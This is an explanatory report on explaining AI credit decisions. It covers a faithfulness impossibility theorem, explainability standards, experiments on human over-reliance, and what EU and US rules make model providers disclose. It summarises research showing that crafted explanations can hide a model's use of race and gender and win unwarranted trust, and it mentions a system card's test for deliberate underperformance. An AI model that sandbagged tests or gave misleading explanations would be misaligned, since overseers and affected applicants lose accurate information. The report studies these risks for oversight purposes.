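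The researchers raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings didn't change. They didn't vary the 1-to-5 ratings, which they based on their reading of the literature because no general metric suits every method. SHAP's first place for Article 86 is still fairly secure. Cutting its rating for resistance to manipulation from 4 to 2, because Slack and colleagues fooled it, would lower its score only to 0.76.

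The rating for faithfulness is more questionable. The study gives SHAP the maximum score for exact Shapley values, while noting that approximations can be less faithful. But even exact values give the man two different main reasons, and a rating of the method as a whole can't show which belongs in his letter. Sovrano and colleagues describe the scores as a guide to promising methods, not proof of compliance. A lender should use them that way, then test its own software on its own model.

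### A proof that complete faithfulness has a price

Some researchers doubt that a complete and readable explanation of a powerful AI is possible. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions can't all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness. They define these terms more narrowly than everyday usage does.

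- **Performance** is −log Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives the true output y for the input x. Lower is better.
- **Complexity** is C(y|x), the length of the shortest computer program that produces y when given x. Mathematicians call it conditional Kolmogorov complexity.
- **Complete faithfulness** means that a fixed program can use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision.
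- **Interpretability** is hard to define, so the proof uses only one thing it requires, which is that the explanation is short.

For any input and output, the theorem then states:

−log Q(y|x) + L × |e| + 2 log(L × |e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits needed for one character, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

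The proof turns the explanation into part of a program for producing y. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate how likely each output is. A standard compression technique then gives shorter codes to more likely outputs, and the code for y is at most about four bits longer than −log Q(y|x). The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces y from x, which by definition can't be shorter than C(y|x). If the AI performs well, the code is short, so the explanation has to be long.

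Suppose the shortest program for a correct answer takes 10,000 bits, and the AI gives that answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Encoding the answer using that probability takes about 2,000 bits, so the explanation must supply about 8,000 more. At seven bits per character, that is about 1,100 characters, or less than a page.

The explanation can be this short because a program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) can't be much larger than the answer itself. A loan decision is either "approved" or "refused", which takes one bit. The constants in the formula are far larger than that, so the theorem puts no useful limit on how short an explanation of one refusal can be.

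The definition of faithfulness doesn't fit refusals either. If the lender's system always gives the same result for the same application, then by that definition "the system refuses this applicant" is a completely faithful explanation, because it fully specifies the output. But it doesn't tell the applicant why he was refused, which is what he wants to know.

The theorem matters more for an explanation of a whole model. A million loan decisions, treated as one long output, could require an explanation of up to a million bits if they follow no simpler pattern and the model still gets them right. Suzuki and Wang also point out that a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, contains 56 billion bits. Someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year and need about 14 years to finish. The parameters themselves are therefore too long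 to be a readable explanation, but a shorter one might still exist.

Nobody can check whether real tasks are complex enough for the theorem to matter, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. If outputs are partly random, even the best possible AI gives each one a low probability. The performance term can then account for all the complexity, so the explanation doesn't have to supply any. Suzuki and Wang construct a task where this doesn't happen, because the correct output is always the same long, patternless string. They acknowledge that the complexity of real language tasks is a hypothesis.

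They conclude that rules for AI should assume no explanation is completely faithful, and that researchers should aim to explain the parts that matter. The second recommendation is sensible, and the law already works this way. Regulation B requires the principal reasons for a decision, and the CJEU rejected a detailed description of every step.

The proof doesn't support the word "always". A scorecard that adds up points for each input is a complete explanation of itself and fits on a page, and the theorem allows such cases when the task is simple enough. The theorem also covers only complete faithfulness, so it doesn't show how close to that a short explanation can get, which Suzuki and Wang leave for future work. A lender couldn't use the theorem to excuse giving a false reason, because an incomplete explanation can still be true.

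### Standards without a pass mark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The first principle is that a system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs. The second is that the people who receive these explanations should be able to understand them, and the third is that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth is that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

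NIST's third principle, explanation accuracy, is close to faithfulness. NIST separates it from the accuracy of the decision, because a system can give a true account of a wrong decision. NIST set no minimum for explanation accuracy and noted that researchers were still developing ways to measure it.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 is a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It describes approaches to explainability and gives guidance on which ones suit the aims of different groups, from developers to end users, at each stage of a system's life. ISO and IEC often publish technical specifications when a field is still too unsettled for a full standard. TS 6254 can help a lender choose an explanation method, but it doesn't set a score that the explanations must reach.

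Companies can set their own pass marks in the meantime. Pathak proposes scoring the quality of each explanation on three measures: how much of the prediction the top-ranked inputs account for (50%), how closely SHAP and LIME agree (30%), and how consistent the explanations of similar decisions are over time (20%). The organisation decides what score an explanation needs and what share of decisions may have explanations that score lower.

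Pathak's only case study is a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. When auditors visited, 23% of its decisions fell short, just under the limit of 25%, but among transactions above $10,000, 62% did. A system can therefore pass overall even when its worst results are in the cases where people have the most at stake.

The paper is weak evidence that the score works. It has a single author, and it treats Article 13 of the AI Act as in force since August 2026, although the EU had postponed it by then. The score is also flawed because its second and third parts compare explanations only with other explanations, so consistently wrong ones could do well on both.

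A supervisor that wanted a better pass mark would have to settle the choices these tests leave open, starting with the baseline. For example, it could require lenders to explain refusals by comparison with approved applicants, and to show that removing the inputs named in the letter changes the score more than removing the others. Under that rule, the man's letter would have to give his income as the main reason, and the supervisor could check this by running the model.

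## Testing whether explanations improve human oversight

The loan officer could read a faithful explanation and still make the same decisions as before. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without them.

### What to measure

Suppose an officer reviews 100 applications for which the lender knows the right decision. The scoring model is right on 80 of them. The officer corrects 10 of the model's 20 errors (50%) but also reverses 15 of its 80 correct recommendations (about 19%), and so ends up right on 75 applications.

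If the officer would have got 70 right without the model, the score has helped, but the lender would have done better still by following the model every time. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call an improvement over the person alone "human augmentation" and reserve "synergy" for combinations that beat both the person alone and the AI alone. A lender that must keep an officer for legal reasons, such as Article 14 of the AI Act, might settle for augmentation. But if it claims that human review makes its system more accurate, it needs evidence of synergy.

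### Visible models and odd apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when the model is simple and they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with the help of a model, a linear formula that added, for example, $350,000 per bathroom. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

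People who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model as a black box, although following it would have improved their estimates of ordinary apartments.

The model overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see its formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with any version of the model did worse than people who had no model.

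The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. A loan officer might likewise gain more from a note that an applicant's income is irregular than from a printout of the scorecard, though none of the participants in these experiments were professionals.

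### Explanations that win agreement

If an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, an explanation can appear to help just by persuading them to follow the AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier studies, including one on loan defaults. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Two tasks involved judging whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the third used logic questions from a law school entrance test.

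On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, which was better than either alone. When they also saw highlights on the words that LIME ranked as most influential, their accuracy was 88%. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the others.

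This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the reviews, even explanations that a researcher wrote by hand did not significantly improve on the automatic ones.

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a model they would otherwise reject. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender, then explained it with a set of if-then rules. The rules left out race and gender and included past failures to appear in court, which the model ignored. The rules still matched the model's output for about 98% of defendants, because other facts about defendants carry much of the same information as race and gender.

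Of the law students who saw the model itself, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading rules. The researchers divided 41 students among four versions, so each group was small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Six other participants could ask for rules broken down by race and gender, and only one of them trusted the model. Supervisors should therefore be able to query a model themselves, since a developer can choose what a ready-made explanation leaves out.

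### When checking is cheap

Results like these led some researchers to think that over-reliance, or accepting an AI's wrong answers, was an unavoidable human bias. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected instead that people in earlier studies had little reason to check the explanations, because checking took about as much effort as doing the task.

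Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations improve human oversight of AI. Most participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In the main studies, the AI's answer was right about 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve alone, but did not measurably reduce it in small and medium ones. The same path written out in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because following it was tedious. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, the 15 people in that group accepted none of the wrong answers. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

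A maze path is an unusually good explanation because anyone who checks it also learns whether the answer is right. A SHAP chart doesn't let the loan officer check the income figure in this way.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone did the same for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. A positive value means the person and the AI did better together.

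| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Together, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | None significant | Larger gains over the person alone |

The new result on explanations is encouraging but weak. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. It also covers only how much people improve with AI over working alone, and that gain can grow when they defer more to a better AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models, so the lender can learn more from it about its language model than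 about its scoring model.

### Doctors who use language models

The most detailed recent evidence about professionals comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system built on a language model, and the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer of their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

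The researchers also looked separately at the cases in which advice could change the result. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician held firm 64.6% of the time. An ideal overseer would score 100% on both, but the results depended heavily on the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
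|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted CORA's correct answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician resisted CORA's wrong answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The citations may not have caused all of this difference. Every physician saw them, so there was no comparison group, and wrong answers that seem well supported might be more believable even without citations. Still, the physicians had the sources in front of them and gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 such cases.

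The physicians probably also did worse than CORA would have done alone. The reported figures imply that CORA was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated. The physicians' accuracy was 82.6%, but that figure also includes other questions.

Randomised trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises fit this pattern. Goh and colleagues (2025) found that physicians using GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it, but took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that an AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but the combination again did not automatically outperform the AI alone. Jabbour and colleagues found that deliberately biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

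The way researchers count errors can make over-reliance look rare. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include all the cases where the AI was right. The same method gives a rate of only 2% for the CORA study (17 of 736 decisions), yet physicians followed CORA's advice in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where it contradicted a correct answer with a wrong one. A supervisor should ask for the rate among cases where the advice was wrong.

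### Why the results differ

People's skill at the task matters, as well as the effort of checking. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments they describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored only 55%, and the two together scored 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to ignore advice about it.

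Bansal and colleagues saw something similar with the book reviews. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these without help, and here explanations made them slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong.

The physicians' expertise did not stop them from accepting wrong answers that a citation seemed to support. Checking that a source supports CORA's answer doesn't show that the answer is right for a particular patient. In a maze, by contrast, a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct.

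*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI. To catch the missing salary, the officer needs the evidence. With only a list of payments, the officer would still have to notice that one was absent. A copy of the whole statement, with the model's label on every line, such as "salary", "rent" or "ignored", would be easier to check. The word "ignored" beside "Miller 2,100.00" would serve the same purpose as the blue path in the maze.

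### Should testing replace explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that explanations of individual decisions can't give doctors the reassurance they want. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a model's decision, but the doctor still has to guess whether the model relied on something medically relevant there. They recommended thoroughly validating a model's performance as a more direct way to establish that it is safe. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

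Later experiments mostly support this view when an explanation is meant to help someone judge a single output. A lender that shows its loan officers SHAP charts has no good reason to assume the officers will catch more errors.

One reply is that testing misses unusual cases. Suppose one applicant in 5,000 has a statement laid out like the one the language model misread. To be 95% confident that the model misreads fewer than 1% of such statements, the lender would need to see it read about 300 of them without error, and finding that many would take about 1.5 million applications. The lender could collect or create such statements, but only if it already suspected the problem. Explanations can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, as LIME did with the text classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

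That is a good reason for developers and auditors to use explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations help the officer. Ghassemi and her colleagues also accepted explanations for troubleshooting. The apartment experiments suggest that showing people details of a model can make them worse at handling unusual cases, and that a plain warning works better.

The other reply is that people are owed reasons for decisions about them. A test result describes thousands of decisions, so an applicant can't use it to contest her own refusal. She is owed reasons whether or not they make the officer more accurate. If a trial finds that an explanatory chart doesn't help the officer, that can justify removing the chart from the officer's screen, but not leaving the reasons out of the applicant's refusal letter.

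### A trial for the loan officer

The lender can run its trial on copies of closed applications, so that no real applicant is harmed. Staff read the statements by hand to establish each true income. They then plant errors in some of the summaries, for example by dropping a salary, and recalculate the scores. The right decision is the one the lender's rules would give with the true income. The lender therefore doesn't need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, but the trial can't show whether the lending rules are any good.

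*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) expects a loan officer to consider exceptional circumstances, such as a recent job change or temporary hardship, so some files should also test this judgement. Experienced staff would have to agree in advance on the right decision for these files.

The lender assigns officers at random to four groups:

| Group | What the officers see |
|---|---|
| No AI | The application form and bank statements |
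| Score | The same, plus the summary and the score |
| Score and reasons | The same as the score group, plus the main reasons according to SHAP |
| Score and labelled statement | The same as the score group, plus the model's label on every line of the statement |

The lender also records what its models would have decided alone. It compares the results for both kinds of explanation with those of the score group. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a similar loan experiment, with one group that had no AI, one that saw the AI's prediction, and four that also saw different kinds of explanation.

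In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged each loan application before they saw any advice, so the researchers could tell when advice changed someone's mind. But judging first may also change how an explanation affects people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing the formula did no harm when people had made their own estimates first. The trial should therefore match the officers' normal work. The lender should include this step only if officers will also work that way after the trial, and should give them their usual time per file and no special bonus.

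Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because officers who find a mistake in every fifth file will probably start looking harder. This makes the trial larger. The number of planted errors each group needs is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that two groups catch. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a rise from 40% to 60%, each group needs about 94 planted errors. If each officer reviews 100 files containing four errors, that means 24 officers per group. One officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so 40 would be safer. A small lender couldn't run a trial this large alone, but several could share one.

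Suppose 40 officers in each group make 4,000 decisions, 160 of them on files with planted errors, and the models are right on all the rest. The results might look like this:

| | Errors caught | Needless overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 0 of 160 | 0 of 3,840 | 96.0% |
| Score | 64 (40%) | 77 (2%) | 95.7% |
| Score and labelled statement | 96 (60%) | 77 (2%) | 96.5% |

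Officers in the score group catch 40% of the errors and still do slightly worse than the models alone. They override only 2% of correct results, but correct results outnumber errors 24 to 1, so the officers introduce more errors than they catch.

The lender shouldn't judge the result by total accuracy alone, because a wrongful refusal and a bad loan harm different people. It should report both kinds of mistake for each group of applicants. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and Chen found in 2019 that a risk score for defendants awaiting trial did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap in them.

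The lender should also log which documents each officer opens. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that outcome measures alone can't distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance. In this trial, an officer who accepted every score without opening any statements would be right 96% of the time.

Before the trial starts, the lender should write down what result would justify keeping an explanation. For example, it might require that officers who see the explanation catch a share of errors at least ten percentage points higher than the score group does, and that their rate of needless overrides be at most half a percentage point higher. The lender should repeat the trial when the language model changes.

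## What model providers tell application developers

The lender can repeat its trial after an update to the language model only if it finds out about the update. It could also plant more realistic errors if it knew which payments the model tends to miss. The model provider is the best source for both kinds of information. How much it shares depends partly on the law and partly on what it chooses to publish.

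### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers release every trained model with a one- or two-page document called a model card. The card should cover who made the model, what it is for, where people shouldn't use it, which data went into training and testing it, and how well it performs. It should give separate results for different groups and conditions, because an average can hide a failure. One of the paper's sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

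A similar card for a model that reads bank statements might show that it finds 99% of salaries paid by companies but only 80% of those paid by private individuals. The lender would then know to check lines such as "Miller 2,100.00", where the payer may be a private individual. But the smile detector had only one use, so its developers knew what to test. The provider of a general-purpose language model can't measure error rates for every use, because one customer has it summarise statements and another has it draft contracts.

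Providers of the most capable models now publish system cards, a format that OpenAI made widely known with its card for GPT-4 in 2023. A system card describes a model and the safeguards around it, such as filters and usage rules, and much of it deals with the dangers the provider looked for before release. Some cards run to more than 200 pages, but many of those pages are for safety researchers and public authorities, so an application developer may not find what it needs.

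Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 is a good example. If the lender used this model, its developers could sort the contents like this:

| Content | Value to the lender's developers |
|---|---|
| The expense audit with the double-counted receipt | Useful. They should have ordinary software calculate every total, and test the model on statements with overlapping entries. |
| Descriptions of the model's activations | Little direct use, because they only have API access. |
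| A check for deliberate underperformance in tests | Little direct use. It is mainly for safety researchers and authorities. |
| The error rate on the lender's statements, with the lender's instructions | Missing. Anthropic has neither the statements nor the instructions. |

The expense audit is the most useful item, but it is a single case, so the developers can't tell from it whether the model makes this mistake in one audit out of ten or one out of ten thousand.

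### What EU law requires

Companies that build on a general-purpose model have a legal right to some information about it. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must prepare documentation for companies that "intend to integrate" the model into their own AI systems, and must keep it up to date. The lender can therefore ask for this documentation before choosing a model.

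The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents. None of the items is specific to lending, but some would help more than others if the lender were investigating the first applicant's missing salary.

| Required item | What it could reveal about the missing salary |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, suitable types of system, and the acceptable use policy | Whether the provider intends the model for reading financial documents |
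| Release date, distribution methods and licence | Nothing about the error, though the release date helps to identify the model |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Nothing specific, because they are the same for every statement |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether the statements were too long, so that the model never received the last pages |
| Tools, software and instructions for integration, and how the model interacts with outside products | Whether the lender connected the model incorrectly |
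| Type, origin and curation of the data for training, testing and validation, where applicable | Perhaps that the model saw few bank statements, or few in the applicant's language |

The lender could find the cause from the maximum input size if the salary was on a page that didn't fit. But no item requires the provider to describe how the model gets from a statement to a summary, either in general or in a particular case. The architecture is the closest item, though learning that the model is a Transformer with 200 billion parameters wouldn't help anyone work out why it overlooked one line.

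More surprisingly, Annex XII, the list for application developers, mentions the data used for testing but not the test results, error rates or known failures. Article 53 does require providers to include the results of their evaluations in the documentation they keep for authorities.

### The form that divides the information

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these lists into a Model Documentation Form, which marks who should receive each item. Some items go to application developers, while others go only to the AI Office and national authorities, and only on request.

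| Subject | What application developers receive | What only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The range that the number of parameters falls into | The number itself, to at least two significant figures |
| Design | A general description of the architecture | The main design choices and the reasons for them |
| Training | Nothing on the training process | The main steps, and what the training optimises |
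| Data | Types, origins and curation methods | How the provider obtained and selected the data, how much it used, and how it looked for biases |
| Resources | Nothing | The computing power and energy used in training |

The items for authorities come closer to explaining the model's behavior than those for developers. If training rewarded short summaries, for example, that might help explain why the model drops entries from long statements. The lender could use this information to choose its test cases, but the form reserves it for authorities, which don't test the lender's product.

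A provider that signs the code's Transparency chapter must keep old versions of its documentation until ten years after it put the model on the market. An applicant who contests a 2026 refusal in 2030 could therefore benefit from a record of the limits the provider stated for the model in 2026. But the record wouldn't let anyone rerun the model, which the provider may have withdrawn years earlier.

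Signatories must also publish contact details for requests. If an application developer needs further information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own duties under the AI Act, signatories must supply it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must still show the European Commission that it complies with Article 53 by other adequate means.

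### Capabilities and limitations

The 14-day rule builds on an open-ended clause in Article 53, which requires the documentation to give application developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The documentation must also contain the items listed in Annex XII, but that is a separate requirement, so a provider that supplies every item may still have told the lender too little.

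Suppose the provider knows from its own tests that the model often misses payments from private individuals. The lender can't have a good understanding of the model without knowing about this limitation, so the lender has a strong argument that the provider must disclose it, even though Annex XII doesn't mention known failures.

The clause would help the lender much less in finding out why the model overlooked the payment in this applicant's file, because the cause of one output isn't a capability or a limitation. If the provider has never tested the model on bank statements, the lender could argue that the provider should, but the clause requires documentation and doesn't mention new tests.

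The lender's own duties under the AI Act give it another argument. It will have to write instructions for use that state how accurate its loan system is, and it can't do that well without knowing where the language model fails. However, this duty won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The duty to explain an automated refusal comes from the GDPR, and Article 53 covers only duties under the AI Act. Article 86 of the Act does require explanations, but from deployers, while the Article 53 clause covers companies' duties as providers of AI systems. The lender is both a deployer and a provider, so the model provider could dispute which role the lender's request concerns.

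Providers can also rely on the clause's protection for intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. Article 53 doesn't state who decides whether a claim of secrecy is justified. If the provider refuses a request on these grounds, the lender has no equivalent of the GDPR procedure in which an authority or court weighs the competing interests.

The lender can complain to the AI Office, though, because Article 89 gives application developers that right. The duties in Article 53 took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to document models they released before August 2025. A fine might persuade a provider to improve its documentation,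 but an investigation would probably take far longer than the lender can wait before choosing a model.

These documentation duties do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if its parameters, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model has systemic risk. A lender that picks a small open model may therefore get no list of known limitations. The exemption is based on the assumption that public parameters make up for missing documents, which may be true for a research laboratory, but few lenders have staff who can discover a model's weaknesses from its parameters.

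### A voluntary template in the United States

The United States has no general law like Article 53, but NIST is working on AI 300-1, a voluntary template for public documentation. The first draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), was published in July, with comments due by 16 September. NIST plans to submit a finished version to the US committee that works on international AI standards, which may propose it as an ISO/IEC standard.

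The template for models has eight main fields:

1. identifying descriptors
2. intended use
3. usage rights and restrictions
4. design
5. training
6. evaluation
7. maintenance and monitoring
8. governance

The draft requires only the first field, recommends the governance field, and leaves the other six optional. A provider could publish just enough to identify its model and truthfully claim that the document conforms to the template.

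NIST did this so that the template would suit every kind of model and organisation. Profiles, which add detail for a particular use, can set stricter rules. The draft includes a default profile that recommends publishing test results, the provider's policy on new versions and any limitations the provider knows of that users might not expect. Even this profile requires little beyond a short description, a version number for the document and, for models that outsiders use under specific terms, the licence.

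Explainability is an optional entry under design, so a provider can leave it out and still conform. The entry covers "any efforts" to ensure that people can understand and interpret how the model produces its outputs and reason about them counterfactually. It is the only item in the EU lists or the NIST draft that directly concerns how a model reaches its outputs. A provider can complete it without explaining anything, because a description of its efforts doesn't have to show that they worked.

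Anyone may write a profile, which can make the template's optional fields mandatory but can't relax its rules. A group of banks could write one for models that read financial documents, requiring entries for error rates by document type and for changes between versions. Providers could ignore the profile, but the banks could make following it a condition of purchase.

The template covers only a model's architecture and parameters. Amironesei and Dunietz exclude whole systems because documentation practices for them are less mature, and because they found no principled way to include some components and leave out others. This exclusion affects anyone who uses a model through an API, since the provider may add hidden formatting instructions or a filter that blocks certain outputs. If a privacy filter removed the name "Miller" from the summary, even perfect documentation of the model wouldn't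 reveal the cause.

### Rules for federal agencies and hospitals

Federal agencies can obtain more information because they can make it a condition of a contract. Memo M-26-04, which the White House budget office issued in December 2025, requires agencies buying language models to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more when necessary, including details of training and evaluations, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters.

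The memo implements an executive order that requires the government's language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The memo's extra questions are therefore about what might bias a model's answers, and vendors don't have to explain individual outputs. A vendor could probably meet much of the basic requirement with the system card it already publishes. The memo doesn't cover private lenders, though a large one could copy the approach in its own contracts.

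The most specific American disclosure list applies to health care. A rule that the federal health IT office finalised in December 2023 requires developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 "source attributes" about each predictive tool they supply as part of that software. A doctor who sees a sepsis warning, for example, should be able to look up which patients the tool is for, what its developer warns against using it for, whether it uses inputs such as race or age, how it performed in tests on outside data, and when the developer plans to update it.

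Annex XII requires none of these performance figures. The health rule can be more specific because a tool that predicts sepsis, like the smile detector, performs a single task. The rule doesn't require an explanation of why a particular patient triggered a warning. The rule's closest requirement is to show which inputs a tool uses, and a doctor can't tell from that which inputs mattered for this patient.

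In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the source attributes as part of a deregulatory package. Hospitals should check whether the repeal is final before relying on the list. If it is, they could still require the same information in their purchasing contracts.

### What the largest companies publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Their latest report, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

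The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall doesn't only reflect changes in the companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators and made others harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026) still treats this edition as the current one and also advises care with the comparison. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

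Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI received no points in the index for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The index counts only public information, but EU law requires providers to give some of these details to application developers. A lender in the EU might therefore receive facts that are missing from the index, though it would have to approach each provider to compare them on those facts.

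No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen a question before may answer it from memory, so its test score can be higher than its accuracy on new documents. If a provider reports 97% accuracy on a public set of financial documents, the lender needs to know whether the model trained on that set. Without this information, the lender has to assume that accuracy on real statements could be lower.

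Another indicator covers quantization, which means storing a model's parameters less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Quantization can change a model's outputs. If the provider tested the full model but sells access to a quantized one, its published results don't exactly describe the model the lender uses.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses score higher on the index. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, and Stanford CRFM reports that the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions, but the index can't confirm that, and four companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

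A company could score 100 on the index without being able to explain its model's decisions, because none of the indicators covers how a model reached a particular output. The closest indicator concerns intermediate tokens, another name for the chain of thought.

### What 97,940 public models disclose

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examines the models that companies and individuals share on Hugging Face. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's identity, licence, data sources and documentation, similar to the parts lists software companies keep. The researchers collected records of 2.9 million models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used an existing open-source tool to generate an inventory for each model and score the inventory's completeness out of 100.

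The mean score of 54.31 makes the documentation look better than it is, because every model got all 20 points the tool gives for required fields, such as the inventory's format and serial number. The models averaged only about six of the 30 points for model-card content.

| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
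| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Explainability | 0% |

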